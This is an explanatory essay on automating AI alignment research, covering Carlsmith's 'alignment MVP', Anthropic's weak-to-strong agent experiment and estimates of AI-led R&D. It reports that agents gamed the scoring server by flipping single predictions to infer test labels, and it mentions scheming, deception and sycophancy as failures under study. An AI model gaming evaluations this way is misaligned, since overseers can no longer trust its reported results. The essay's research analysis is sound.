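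The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that it should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that people may have no good alternative. If AI speeds up the development of stronger models while safety work still depends on scarce human researchers, safety work will fall behind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a version of the plan that starts with agents for empirical work. People would also have to confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

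### Work with a test and work without one

Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on models. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways too. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many of the tasks involved are ordinary machine-learning engineering. Conceptual alignment research includes deciding what would count as safe, which failures to look for, and whether a plan for a system nobody has built yet would work.

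Suppose a team wants to know whether a model deceives its users. Counting the model's false statements under different training methods is empirical work. Somebody also has to decide whether a true but misleading answer counts as deception, and whether good behaviour in a test is informative if the model can tell it is being tested. An agent could spend a week lowering the count without addressing either question.

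Carlsmith calls research conceptual if no experiment or proof can settle it by the time people need a verdict, so they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, because other scientists could test its predictions.

He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because experts have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology. Their record in philosophy and forecasting is much weaker, and disagreements in those subjects last a very long time. Without a reliable way to evaluate an AI system's work, developers may reward it for flattering their biases or for cheating, or may be unable to tell whether the work is good.

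Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

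The performance of research agents in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the first step. Carlsmith lists choosing a productive next experiment as one of the judgments experts in an empirical science have to make. The agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at choosing experiments, although they had no trouble running them. Experts' good record also comes mainly from judging results, often over many years. In the Stanford execution study, experts' scores for untested proposals did not predict the scores after testing well. So an empirical alignment project may be hard to choose even if it is easy to check once finished.

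A reader's reply on LessWrong to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the broader objection that capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can eventually judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but judging alignment research depends on fallible people. Carlsmith himself notes that a mistake in capabilities work usually means a failed training run and another attempt, whereas a mistake in arguing that a dangerous system is safe might not allow a second try.

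### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The best-known test of automated alignment research so far is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its labels contain mistakes, so this is a version of the wrong-labels problem, and the strong model would ideally learn the intended task without copying the errors.

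The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 65% and C is 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

People chose the problem, the measure, the data and the two models, which had about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received working code for earlier methods, a shared forum, and a server that scored their predictions. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or changing the weight of each training example. The agents chose their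 own methods and experiments.

One agent's method estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, combined this with the strong model's own predictions, and trained on the corrected labels, reaching a PGR of 0.78. Another method kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted patterns in the strong model's internal representations, and reached 0.75. The agents' best result was 0.97, after five days, 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

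The agents did extremely well, but the comparison with human researchers favours them because the humans were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the entries that cheated.

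The gains carried over only partly. With no changes other than tuning, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved results by half a percentage point, which could easily have been noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full paper identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues made only this one attempt, and they suspect that they did not properly draw out the large model's own opinions.

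A follow-up in August 2026 was more encouraging. Anthropic had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of longer conversations. On deception, it beat ideas from experienced researchers. But the agents were told which failures to reduce, so the results don't show that they could identify new ones.

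### People choose the questions and agents run the experiments

Wen and colleagues think that alignment research has too few people to pursue all its promising directions. If agents take over the well-specified problems, human researchers can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones. The agents' weakness at framing questions would then matter much less, because people would do the framing.

Their own experiment supports it. When the agents started without assigned directions, they soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and their final score was a little under three times the human baseline. With assigned directions, it was more than four times the baseline. The directions, a short list of hints from people, made a large difference, much as one sentence about the research area did in Fujimura's runs. More detailed guidance made the results worse,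 whether it was a fixed workflow or a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance for the agents to choose from.

Wen and colleagues also question whether agents need research taste, since they could try many varied ideas and keep whatever works. This is reasonable when a server can identify the best idea within minutes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* classes the weak-to-strong experiment as a verifiable task because it had such a server, which the shadow evaluations lacked. Most alignment questions would first need a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues accept this and expect the main difficulty to move from finding ideas to designing evaluations. But designing an evaluation requires deciding what would count as success, which is a large part of framing the question.

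### When framing becomes the bottleneck

If people continue to frame the research questions, the time they take limits how much agents can speed up a project. Suppose framing takes 20% of the time on a project and agents make the other 80% ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times faster. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

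The calculation assumes that agents don't change how long framing takes and that the steps happen in sequence. In practice, researchers often reframe a question after seeing results, so faster experiments may create more framing work. The calculation also assumes that checking speeds up too. If people must still do checks that used to take 10% of the time, and only the remaining 70% becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup falls to a factor of 2.7.

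A less obvious assumption is that the people who used to run experiments can switch to framing research questions. Someone who spent one day a week on framing would now spend about three and a half. If only a few senior researchers frame questions well and they already have no spare time, the laboratory cannot start projects any faster than before.

Making experiments easier to run may partly make up for a shortage of well-framed questions, because a laboratory can test more questions and worry less about each. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has used a similar bottleneck model to study faster coding. One reader replied that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates why more tests need not produce more successes.

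Computing power is another limit, and estimates of its effect vary widely. Anthropic suggested that doubling its overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making the staff's work about five times faster would be enough.

For safety, the speed of alignment research relative to capabilities research matters more than the exact speed-up. Suppose, hypothetically, that framing takes 20% of the time in alignment research but only 5% in capabilities research, where a standard score often defines the goal. If everything except framing became ten times faster, alignment research would speed up 3.6 times and capabilities research 6.9 times, so alignment research would fall behind.

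### How much research AI leads now

Anthropic estimates from internal work records, including Slack messages, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The AI identifies the problem itself only at level 5, and none of the work that Anthropic measured reached that level.

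The 26% therefore mainly measures how much AI carries out research that a person has asked for. Level 5 requires the AI to develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement, as well as choose the problem, so it doesn't isolate problem choice either. A system that chose excellent problems but needed a person's approval before deployment would not qualify. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how automated each one is, which could show progress on problem choice separately.

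Mint also reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the part driven by AI. Anthropic's agents were thus doing proportionally more safety work than the company as a whole, though one week is a small sample.

Outside evaluators have since examined whether this help speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto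 freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain. A doubling on such tasks is little evidence that the models have become better at choosing problems.

### Models that may soon do both

Framing research questions will stay a bottleneck only as long as people do it better than AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 454* (2026) that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He thinks that ability would remove the only meaningful part people played in the weak-to-strong experiment.

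AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and so far engineering has come first. Some kinds of research judgement are now improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. TasteVal also found rapid progress in choosing experiments. In both cases, however, people had already set the overall goal.

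Anthropic suggests that developers could close the remaining gap if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects. Developers could then use those methods to train models on tasks that people judge imperfectly, such as planning a research project. This is close to Carlsmith's strategy, because agents would use a problem with a clear score to get better at problems without one. The plan depends on finding methods that transfer well, and the April experiment had mixed results on transfer.

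In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. On Anthropic's scale, work that Claude "leads" still starts with a person's prompt. So even if Todd's extrapolation is right about how much work Claude will lead, it can't show when Claude will be able to decide which safety problems need work.
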